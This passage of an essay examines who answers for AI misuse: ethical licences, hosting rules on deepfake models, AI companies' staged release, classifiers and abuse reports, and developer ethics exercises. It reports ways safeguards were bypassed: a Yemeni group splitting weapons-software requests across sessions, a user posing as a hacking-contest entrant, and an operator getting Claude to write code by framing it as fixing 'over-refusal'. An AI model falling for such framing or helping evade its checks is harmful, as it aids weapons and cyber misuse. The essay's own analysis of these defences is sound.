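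Large companies neglect even simple licence obligations, such as including the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 items that major organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, had released under permissive licences, and only seven contained both. If well-staffed companies omit these, a volunteer can't expect a long list of forbidden uses to remain attached after several rounds of copying.

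Detecting an actual breach is harder still. Software can find a restricted model inside a program, but McDuff and colleagues point out that it may not reveal what people do with the model. Although they favour such licences, they call the tools for tracking such use "severely lacking".

The clearest known case of enforcement is discouraging, because a licence clause stopped people from mocking a powerful politician. In August 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they wanted. Its staff cited a component's licence, which banned political and religious activities. Hugging Face said that the rights holder had requested the removal, but Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind the request. GitHub had received similar requests from the Chinese authorities in 2021 and apparently refused to remove many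 of the projects worldwide.

### The dispute over ethical licences

The Open Source Initiative maintains the Open Source Definition, which bars licences from discriminating against any person, group or field of activity. Promoters of RAIL and the Hippocratic License accept that their licences don't meet this definition. They disagree with the definition's defenders about whether software should be free for harmful uses as well as good ones.

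Free-software advocates object to licences that forbid harmful uses, on both practical and moral grounds. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman argues that a licence forbidding torture would achieve nothing, because developers depend on the state to enforce licences and a state that tortures will ignore them. People also disagree about what is harmful. If every developer added restrictions based on personal objections, an honest user would have to check the licences of hundreds of components before starting a task, and many would give up and buy proprietary software. Stallman also thinks that developers should not have this power over users, just as a company that sells pens should not control what people write.

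In April 2026, the Free Software Foundation called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. It also criticised them for not requiring developers to publish training data or source code, as Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reports. That is a fair complaint about openness, but it applies equally to a model released under a permissive licence without its training data.

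In *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leading figure in the Ethical Source movement, asks whether developers' reasons for not restricting the use of their software are "comforting fictions". These include Freedom 0 and the inevitability claim, which Widder heard from deepfake developers. The Organization for Ethical Source rejects the idea that technology is neutral and wants developers to consider the people their software affects, as well as other developers. On this view, developers who let anyone use a program for any purpose have made a moral choice, and the licence doesn't remove their responsibility for it.

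I think Ehmke's side is right that an unrestricted licence is a choice, but this doesn't make it the wrong one. Restrictions can hinder honest users. Under Stable Diffusion's licence, a clinic that trains the model to help interpret scans breaks the ban on medical uses even if its doctors check every result. The RAIL Initiative suggests asking the owner for a separate licence, which may be difficult when many people have contributed.

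Stallman's practical objection is persuasive for governments and anonymous abusers, but less so for companies, which have lawyers who read licences, assets to lose and names that people can look up. Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter such users surprisingly well. In *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* (2023), Mitchell answers critics who say that words such as "harm" are too vague to have any legal effect by disputing that any such rule exists. An older explanation of *The Hippocratic License* compares it to computer security, where each obstacle helps even though none is certain to work.

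Stallman also leaves developers more responsibility than many who invoke Freedom 0 admit. Developers decide which functions to write, and he says they need not add ones that lend themselves to uses they disapprove of. The Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse* likewise concedes that letting anyone use harmful software for any purpose can cause harm that closed software does not.

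### What hosting sites can remove

A hosting site can delete a model or make it harder to get without winning a lawsuit. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful forum, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and put the model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Its chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the demonstration, but the staff eventually blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

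Hugging Face also lets developers gate a model, so that users must accept the licence and share their contact details before they can download it. This makes the licence more likely to bind them. Unlike structured access through a company's own servers, this control ends once the model is downloaded, and one user can then give copies to many people who haven't accepted the licence.

GitHub's rules against tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images also depend on enforcement. Gorwa and Veale found that several copies of DeepNude were apparently still on the site in autumn 2023, four years after GitHub began removing them.

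*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), from the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best evidence on how rules affect what a site hosts. It examines variants of general image models that users had trained to depict particular people. A common technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on to it. According to online guides, this takes as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

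The researchers counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded these variants about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. At least one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also selected 15,349 reasonably popular variants of two model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They read each variant's name and description and labelled it by hand.

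| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants labelled | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Variants made to depict an identifiable person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
| Rule on real people at the time | No content published without the consent of the people it represents | No suggestive depictions, but no clear ban on models of people who had not consented |

About 96% of the variants that depicted a real person were of women. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures don't measure how many sexual images people made. However, 14.5% of Civitai's "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy". Only 0.2% were tagged "nude", perhaps because uploaders knew that an openly sexual label would break the rules.

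The stricter rule may explain part of the difference between the sites, but their audiences and the way the researchers selected models may also have contributed. Civitai attracted people who wanted to make pictures, while Hugging Face served AI developers of every kind. Civitai's ban on realistic depictions of children is better evidence that rules can work. The researchers found no model made to produce such images, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child abuse material.

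Removing a few accounts could also have had a large effect. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" variants, and one of them had uploaded 975.

In 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people. 404 Media attributed the ban to pressure from payment companies. Civitai needed these companies to collect its income, so they could bring about a change that victims and researchers had not. Users moved about 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, even though it has a stricter written rule on consent. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. Many of the rest may be on other sites or in private collections, but they are probably harder for a casual visitor to find.

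Lawmakers have added to the pressure. The Take It Down Act, which the United States passed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Unlike Britain's new offences and the European Union's ban, it doesn't cover the tools that produce the images.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, requires large providers to revoke a licence when they learn that someone has removed a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. GitHub objects that this requirement conflicts with open-source licensing. Kühn (2026) argues in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* that GitHub is mistaken.

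### Who answers for the rule

Licences, hosting rules and community norms, such as the face-swapping project's refusal to help with pornography, deter different people.

| Measure | Whom it can stop | How people avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence that restricts use | Companies and others who have something to lose in court | Ignore it anonymously, or choose an unrestricted model |
| Hosting rule | Casual users, and uploaders who want a large audience | Move to another site, disguise the purpose or share copies privately |
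| Community norm | Beginners who need help, and contributors who value their reputation | Follow a public tutorial, or hide what the help is for |

A licence is unlikely to deter a man who wants fake nudes of a colleague, because nobody will know that he broke it. A hosting rule may stop him if he can't find the right model elsewhere. A surveillance company can keep its own copy of a model and pay its own engineers, so hosting rules are unlikely to stop it, but its lawyers may worry about breaching a licence.

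Choosing a licence can make developers think about misuse. An online tool for writing RAIL licences has ten standard clauses and fifteen optional ones. People created 308 licences with it in 14 months, and about half of them customised the clauses.

A licence that restricts use can become the developer's excuse. Mitchell asks whether developers who adopt Open RAIL-M want to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it". Both that licence and the Hippocratic License protect the developer from liability, as most free-software licences do, and Open RAIL-M makes users accountable for what they generate. Some uploaders on Civitai did even less. They asked users not to make sexual images but described no safeguard against it. A developer who takes the restrictions seriously would publish an address for complaints and ask hosting sites to remove versions that break the terms, which a volunteer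 could do in an hour or two a month. The Hippocratic License gives victims more power than RAIL does, but they must still find a lawyer and pay for the case.

Hosting rules move much of the responsibility to the site. That is reasonable for removing models, because the site has staff and can see all the copies it hosts, while a developer may not know they exist. But the rules are a poor excuse for uploading a model in the first place. In 2024, someone who published a model of a real woman on Civitai without her consent could defend it by pointing out that the site allowed it.

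Responsibility for enforcing community norms is the hardest to pass on, because a particular person has to read a request and refuse it. These norms also affect the fewest people, since most people who downloaded the celebrity models never had to ask anyone for help.

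## Release decisions and misuse monitoring at AI companies

A company that runs a model on its own servers, as xAI does with Grok, can't honestly claim that it has no control over misuse, and the largest AI companies seldom do. They more often point to how carefully they release and monitor their models, and argue that someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos

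In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a much smaller version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. This approach, called staged release, gave OpenAI and outside researchers a few months to look for abuse before each larger version came out.

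OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That was only mildly reassuring, because people ran the published versions on their own computers, where OpenAI could not see how they were used. Critics called OpenAI's delay in releasing the full model a publicity stunt. The delay was also easy to undercut, as two young computer scientists showed in August by publishing their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

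Staged release gives people time to prepare, but at the last stage the developer permanently gives up control of the model. Structured access avoids this by keeping the model on the company's servers. OpenAI used this approach for GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2026 companies were using it for models far more dangerous than GPT-2.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. This let them look for and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. By June they had found more than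 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), a public version followed less than three months after the limited release. Anthropic began offering the model in two forms, without having decided that it was harmless, and has kept this arrangement since. In the November version, Fable 5.2 is open to all users and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

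Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The company also keeps records of Fable use for 30 days by default, which helps it notice attacks spread over many requests.

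The classifiers inevitably catch harmless users too. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send a million security questions a day, 200 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of the attackers' questions and wrongly flags 4% of the others will stop 198 dangerous requests and divert almost 40,000 harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's classifiers to block some requests that were probably benign. It spares some professionals this inconvenience by vetting them, and since October its programme for security teams has had three levels of access.

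A company that vets its customers can verify who they are more easily than it can predict what their employees will do next year. Vetting also leaves the company to decide who gets access, and most of the first named partners were large corporations. Maintainers of open-source software could apply too, and Anthropic gave $4 million to organisations that support them, but a small charity with one technician would have struggled to get access.

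A company can withdraw a hosted model. On 12 June, three days after the first Fable launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. ThreatBook could not suspend CyberStrikeAI in this way because other people already had copies.

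### How news of misuse reaches the builders

AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. Automated systems flag possible violations, and investigators look for accounts that belong to the same group. If they find a violation, the company can ban the accounts, warn other companies, and share what it learned with the people who build the safeguards. Companies describe some of these cases in public reports. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

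AI companies often first learn of misuse from outsiders. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about a political campaign in Kenya that used Claude to write batches of 50 posts resembling spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account and built a way to detect the same pattern.

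Blaming users is also harder to justify in the Cambodian case, because some of the people typing scam messages may have been victims of trafficking. Some of the conversations mentioned workers' debts, detention and attempts to escape, though OpenAI couldn't establish each person's circumstances. Threatening trafficked workers with a ban or prosecution would hardly have deterred them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but the group hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions, so that no single session revealed the whole plan.

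Anthropic's investigators discovered the group while looking for people using Claude for weapons work, but the group had already test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with companies and public bodies. It used findings from this and five other weapons cases to improve its safeguards, and launched new classifiers to detect and block work on weapons and powerful explosives.

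The builders therefore did learn about the misuse, and the product changed afterward, but by then the group had already built simulation software that works without Claude. Anthropic gives no figures on how well the new classifiers work, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a similar group would get as far today.

The dispute behind the June suspension produced better evidence of a repair. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). As a result, more people doing ordinary programming had harmless requests blocked. The Amazon researchers were not attackers, however, and a weakness that someone has carefully documented is much easier to repair than one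 that a criminal is hiding.

Google publishes similar reports. Its *AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a user who got around a refusal by Google's Gemini model by claiming to be in a hacking contest. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports from all three companies and concluded that attackers used language models mostly to speed up familiar work and rarely for novel attacks. That conclusion may already understate the problem, because AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack in most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026.

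### What the reports cannot show

Abuse reports can't show how common misuse is, partly because they leave out any misuse the company failed to notice. Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. It also analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, but included only those with enough detail to study.

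Chatbot companies also have difficulty measuring the harm. The Cambodian scammers' messages suggested that they had contacted hundreds of people and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses. Outsiders can seldom check a company's account of who was behind an operation. Companies have a commercial interest in looking vigilant, but also in not advertising how useful their products are to criminals, so their accounts could be biased toward either overstating or understating misuse.

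A ban doesn't always keep a user out. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. One request concerned research that can help people develop vaccines but could also make a virus spread more easily or evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the exchanges and the company banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days.

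The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude itself wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had described the task as reducing "over-refusal". That term is as clear a euphemism as any in the computer-vision papers, since it makes a refusal sound like a fault in the product and leaves out what the model was refusing to do.

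On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted ones. An open model run on an attacker's own computer leaves no record with any AI company, and resold access leaves one under somebody else's name. If a company reports fewer cases, attackers may therefore have given up, or they may have moved to tools the company can't monitor.

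Even so, safeguards can do more than move misuse elsewhere. Anthropic also describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers on the company's stronger models confined this person to two of its weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates provided mostly clerical help with data and study design. Although the estimate is the company's own, the safeguards partly succeeded because a determined user got worse help.

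### The argument from competition

AI companies also defend their decision to build such powerful models. In a 2015 email that later came out in court, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that AI almost certainly couldn't be stopped, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI, makes a similar argument. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company calls its strategy a "calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier.

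A company that makes the competition argument is claiming more than the face-swapping volunteers, who argued that their contribution made no difference. The company has to show that its contribution makes things better. This is true only if others would build the technology about as soon anyway, the company's own work won't speed them up much, and the company will stay more careful than they are.

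Some evidence supports the first point. Happe and colleagues report that in the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has comparable capabilities. If Anthropic had abandoned Mythos, the world would probably have gained little time, and the organisations that used it to repair their software would have lost a useful tool. But OpenAI could make much the same argument about Anthropic, and, as with the rival face-swapping programs, the argument doesn't show what would have happened if both had held back.

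Anthropic used a narrower version of the argument in June and tested it by giving other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, since the government had just forced its best models off the market. But this is the right kind of evidence, because it compares what a person could do with and without the product. Anthropic still blocked the technique, and the availability of the same help elsewhere would have been a poor reason to keep providing it when the company could stop.

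Evidence that a careful company helps its less careful rivals would count against the argument. Rivals can benefit through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to distill Claude and warns that the copies could spread nearly the same abilities without the safeguards. Fable has a classifier to guard against distillation, but rivals could not have tried to copy Fable if it had never been built.

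The argument would also be weaker if competition made the company less careful. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it could ensure in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but the same reasoning could excuse dropping any precaution that puts a company at a disadvantage. A company's care is a weak reason to prefer it at the frontier if that care lasts only until a rival catches up.

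The limited release of Mythos is evidence to the contrary, because Anthropic held back a product that many customers would have paid for. Anthropic also lost business by refusing to drop two limits on military use. The record is therefore mixed, and it would be unfair to treat the argument as a mere excuse.

A company that sincerely believes competition leaves it no choice should want rules that bind its competitors too, and its claim would be much harder to believe if it fought every such rule. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic calls for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

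### Leaving ethics to the specialists

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Their employers had published ethical principles, but these often had little connection with what product teams did. The workers struggled to get attention before product launches. Managers rewarded measurable progress, which ethics work seldom produced, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Those who raised problems took a personal risk, especially those from marginalised groups.

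Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, found that engineers often regarded the paperwork for releasing a system, which included ethics questionnaires, as a chore. He interviewed 75 people, including researchers, company developers, open-source contributors and activists, and this paperwork was the most common answer when he asked what they disliked. One machine-learning engineer, the only woman on her team, had worked out the release steps for one product. Since then, her colleagues had told her, "you know how to do it. You go ahead and do it."

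Having one employee fill in every ethics questionnaire saved her colleagues time and presumably made her faster at the forms. But the questionnaire is supposed to make the people who built a system think about what it could do to others. Under this arrangement, her colleagues can release product after product without thinking about that. They may even feel more comfortable than if there were no form, because they know someone has dealt with it.

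Widder didn't measure whether the other engineers thought less about misuse, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a finding. It fits Bandura's account of diffusion of responsibility, and the defence contractor's technical lead who was glad to "turn a blind eye" described much the same relief. A study could test this explanation by comparing how many problems ordinary engineers report before and after their company sets up a specialist team.

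Abolishing the specialists isn't an obvious improvement. When Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams, it said it had moved people into the product teams. In principle this brings the work closer to the engineers, but it can also leave one person alone in a group whose manager wants to launch soon. Some tasks also need specialists. An ordinary programmer could not have traced the Yemeni group's accounts or judged the bird flu experiments.

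Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* and found no guaranteed way to make companies take responsible AI work more seriously. Anthropic could not launch Fable without cybersecurity safeguards, and in the month before the launch it moved staff from various teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. This suggests that a launch deadline can help specialists when the release depends on their work. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed, by contrast, had to compete with launches for attention.

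### What the law requires

Several American states now require the largest developers to do some of what they previously did voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

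New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state had required when the governor signed it in July, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

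Audits could fill part of the gap left by voluntary reports. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company followed its own framework, which readers of published case studies cannot do. The usefulness of audits will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and how demanding the framework is, since a company can comply with a weak one.

These laws do little about most of the misuse that people suffer. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A fake nude of a colleague or a romance scam that takes someone's savings falls far below that threshold. Victims of harms like these still depend on other laws and on the company's own rules.

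SB 53 also protects whistleblowers by barring developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. The updates matter because an engineer who reports a problem and hears nothing has little reason to report the next one.

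However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and much dangerous conduct in AI development is legal. The engineer can still take the concern to the safety team, whose members have the stronger protection, and hope they pursue it.

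## Experiments and exercises that make developers consider misuse

Most of the developers in the earlier cases had thought about misuse, if only because critics made them, but others have never considered it. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to talk about how people might misuse software like its own. The company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, tried this with their own program. It proposed known chemical weapons and many new molecules that it predicted would be toxic, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

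In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* (2022), Ekins and three co-authors wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". They had spent decades using computers to improve human health. They knew vaguely that people worried about work with pathogens and toxic chemicals, but thought the worry did not apply to them because they worked on computers. Even their projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not changed their minds.

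The researchers stopped once they saw the results, without narrowing down the list or testing any of the molecules. They left details out of their publication, and the editor and reviewers cut more. They proposed that developers vet users and offer such models through a controlled service, and said they would restrict their own public models. Ekins has since recommended weighing benefits and risks before a project starts, including asking "Should the work even be done?" He also wonders whether publishing the result was right, although it led to briefings and invitations from several governments.

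The exercise showed the team's inattention to misuse more clearly than it showed how dangerous the software was. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought regulating the software could be premature until someone showed that it would really help a weapon-maker.

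### Not noticing and explaining away

Developers who have never thought about misuse don't need excuses for it. At Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a question from outside the company first prompted the self-reproach that Bandura describes. The face-swapping developers, by contrast, had discussed misuse for years, and another reminder would probably have led them to repeat their argument that the genie was out of the bottle.

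Someone who hasn't noticed a danger therefore needs information or a timely prompt, while someone who has explained it away needs a colleague who will check whether the explanation is true, or a funder or employer who won't accept it. In practice, people partly overlook a danger and partly explain it away. Thinking "we work on computers" kept the drug-discovery team from considering misuse, but they could also have used it as an excuse.

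For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer-science researchers from ten North American universities, half of them doctoral students or postdocs and half professors. All did applied work, and nine had released a product to the public. They generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research, but they rarely did so. They had no formal method for it, and academia rewarded them for publishing quickly.

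A method would help with the first obstacle but not the second, since a researcher competing with a rival laboratory may still leave the new form until just before the deadline. The interviewers also first explained that the topic was relatively new to computer science, so that nobody would feel accused. This probably made people more candid, but it also gave them a reason for not having thought about the topic.

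Parvin and Pollock argue that the phrase "unintended consequences" lets people avoid responsibility for results they could have foreseen. Do and colleagues cite them and point out that a consequence can be unintended and still anticipated. For example, someone who releases a voice-cloning program doesn't intend fraud but can easily predict it.

### What developers of biological models promised and did

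Protein designers, who use AI to invent new proteins for medicines and other purposes, began discussing misuse together at a summit in Seattle in October 2023. The pledge that followed commits signatories to "refrain from research that is likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse" (UW Medicine, *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*). More than 170 heads of research teams signed in 2024 (Institute for Protein Design, *Responsible AI in Protein Science*). They include the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize that year.

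The signatories also agreed to develop tests for dangerous capabilities, run them before releasing a model, report worrying research, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The DNA promise is the easiest to check, because a university can look at the invoices. Under the promise to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, the person who wants to do the research judges the likely harm.

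*AI and biosecurity* (2024) calls such agreements necessary but insufficient. Society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect people in medical trials or to keep live Ebola virus in the laboratory. Two of the article's authors had signed the pledge as supporters, so this criticism comes partly from people who saw value in it.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of three biological models, ESM3-open, Evo 1 and Evo 2, left some data about viruses out of training. This made the models worse at tasks relevant to misuse and preserved their general usefulness, although other people can add the missing data later. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that some AI companies have also been slow to give the public access to agents that can operate biological tools.

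These developers are exceptions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards for 95% of the frontier language models in its database, but for only 1.4% of the biological models that are not language models. Across the whole database, 2.5% of models had a documented risk assessment. The figures don't separate people who signed the pledge from people who didn't. Most biological models pose no substantial risk, so many may not need safeguards. But developers should normally have to assess a model's risks before concluding that it is harmless, and very few documented an assessment.

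As of June 2026, Hanke and colleagues knew of no legally binding rules against the misuse of biological models. They want a review before training begins whenever researchers can reasonably expect a dangerous capability or plan to use sensitive data about pathogens. This is practical for many of these models because developers build them for one specific task and know from the start what it is. Members of the pledge's community have made a similar recommendation, and the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* of January 2025 proposed actions for scientists, policymakers and funders.

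Early review would have suited the drug-discovery team well, but it works less well for researchers with something to lose. At a university, the lead researcher would have to flag the project, and Hanke and colleagues concede that some might keep quiet if they expected to lose time or funding.

### Codes, games and workshops

The easiest remedy is to remind people of their duties. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society whose code tells members to avoid harm, among other things. The researchers asked 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers what they would do in 11 short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the code and found no observable difference between their answers and those of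 a control group.

The experiment tested only a single reminder in invented situations, so an employer who enforced the code might get a different result. Still, the finding isn't very surprising, because most developers already know that they should avoid harm. The developer of a face-swapping program can't learn from a code how many people use the program to make pornography, and someone who believes that only users can do wrong will read "avoid harm" as advice for users.

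In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) tried a game. Players draw a card naming a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, and combine it with cards naming a type of user, such as a blind user, or an unusual event, such as a swarm of locusts. Then they discuss what could go wrong. Three company teams and a group of activists, 16 people in all, played for an hour and a half, and all but one gave individual interviews afterwards.

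The researchers wanted to know what gives people a "licence to critique", meaning the freedom to raise concerns that no guideline lists. The game broadened the conversation, but in ordinary meetings people's willingness to criticise depended on who held power in the group and what counted as within "scope". A team may be free to discuss whether its camera works equally well for everyone, but not whether the company should sell it to a prison.

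Widder and colleagues concluded that such games were unlikely to change products directly. Players can easily invent disasters for a food-delivery robot, partly because none of them has to cancel it. But the game could help people find colleagues who share their worries, so that an engineer with concerns doesn't have to object alone. All four teams had discussed AI ethics before, so the study can't show how teams new to the subject would play.

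*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate exercise at Google. Facilitators help a team notice the ethical questions in its own work, discuss them using imagined scenarios, and decide what to do about them. Google held more than 50 of these workshops in about two years, which at least shows that busy product teams will take part.

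Working on the team's real product removes one weakness of the card game. But Lange and colleagues described and argued for a method without randomly assigning some teams to a workshop and others to none. Teams that agree to spend hours on ethics may already be more willing to change a product, so without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the workshop added.

### Stories about a developer's own product

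Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI [Responsible AI] Applies to My Model*, focused on people who would rather not take part. The researchers first spent about 22 hours observing an organisation whose governance team had written templates, provided training and coached staff. Data scientists mostly ignored the material or filled it in afterwards to satisfy clients. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project."

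Nahar and colleagues suspected that staff had heard so much about biased hiring and policing software that they thought those were the only problems. The researchers therefore had a language model write "sticky stories", short accounts of a severe and surprising harm that the participant's own system might cause. In one example, a maintenance system detects that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs, until the one disabled employee who needs it is trapped inside for hours.

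The researchers advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general, to avoid attracting only enthusiasts. They got usable data from 29 practitioners. Each practitioner first listed possible harms from their own project without any stories, then did a similar task with either sticky stories or ordinary ones of the same length.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
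|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm listed in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

Time on task rose by 11% from the first task to the second with ordinary stories and by 207% with sticky ones. The second figure slightly overstates the effect, because the people who later got sticky stories had been quicker on the first task. On the second task alone, they spent twice as long as those who got ordinary stories, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for each person's earlier speed. Participants spent some of the extra time reading. One asked for three additional stories and spent 31 minutes on the task.

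The changes in what people wrote are more impressive. One participant, who worked on software that generates code, thought the risk of social harm was very low and listed no harms in the first task. After reading the stories, the participant still found them implausible but admitted that the system could work badly for code written in languages other than English. A participant who read ordinary stories asked whether copying and pasting one of them would be enough.

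Two months later the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. Six had read sticky stories and described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and checking training data more carefully. The three who had read ordinary stories reported little or no change. Nahar and colleagues rightly draw no statistical conclusion from nine replies, and people who had changed something were probably more willing to reply.

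The study also concerned fairness, not misuse. Correcting a bias usually makes a product better for its customers, but preventing misuse may require removing something they like. It isn't clear that a story would be enough to persuade developers to do that. The researchers also selected the stories for severity and surprise rather than likelihood, and readers found some of them far-fetched. A team could spend an afternoon discussing an unlikely case, such as a trapped employee, and overlook a more common one, such as fraud.

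### Review as a condition of funding

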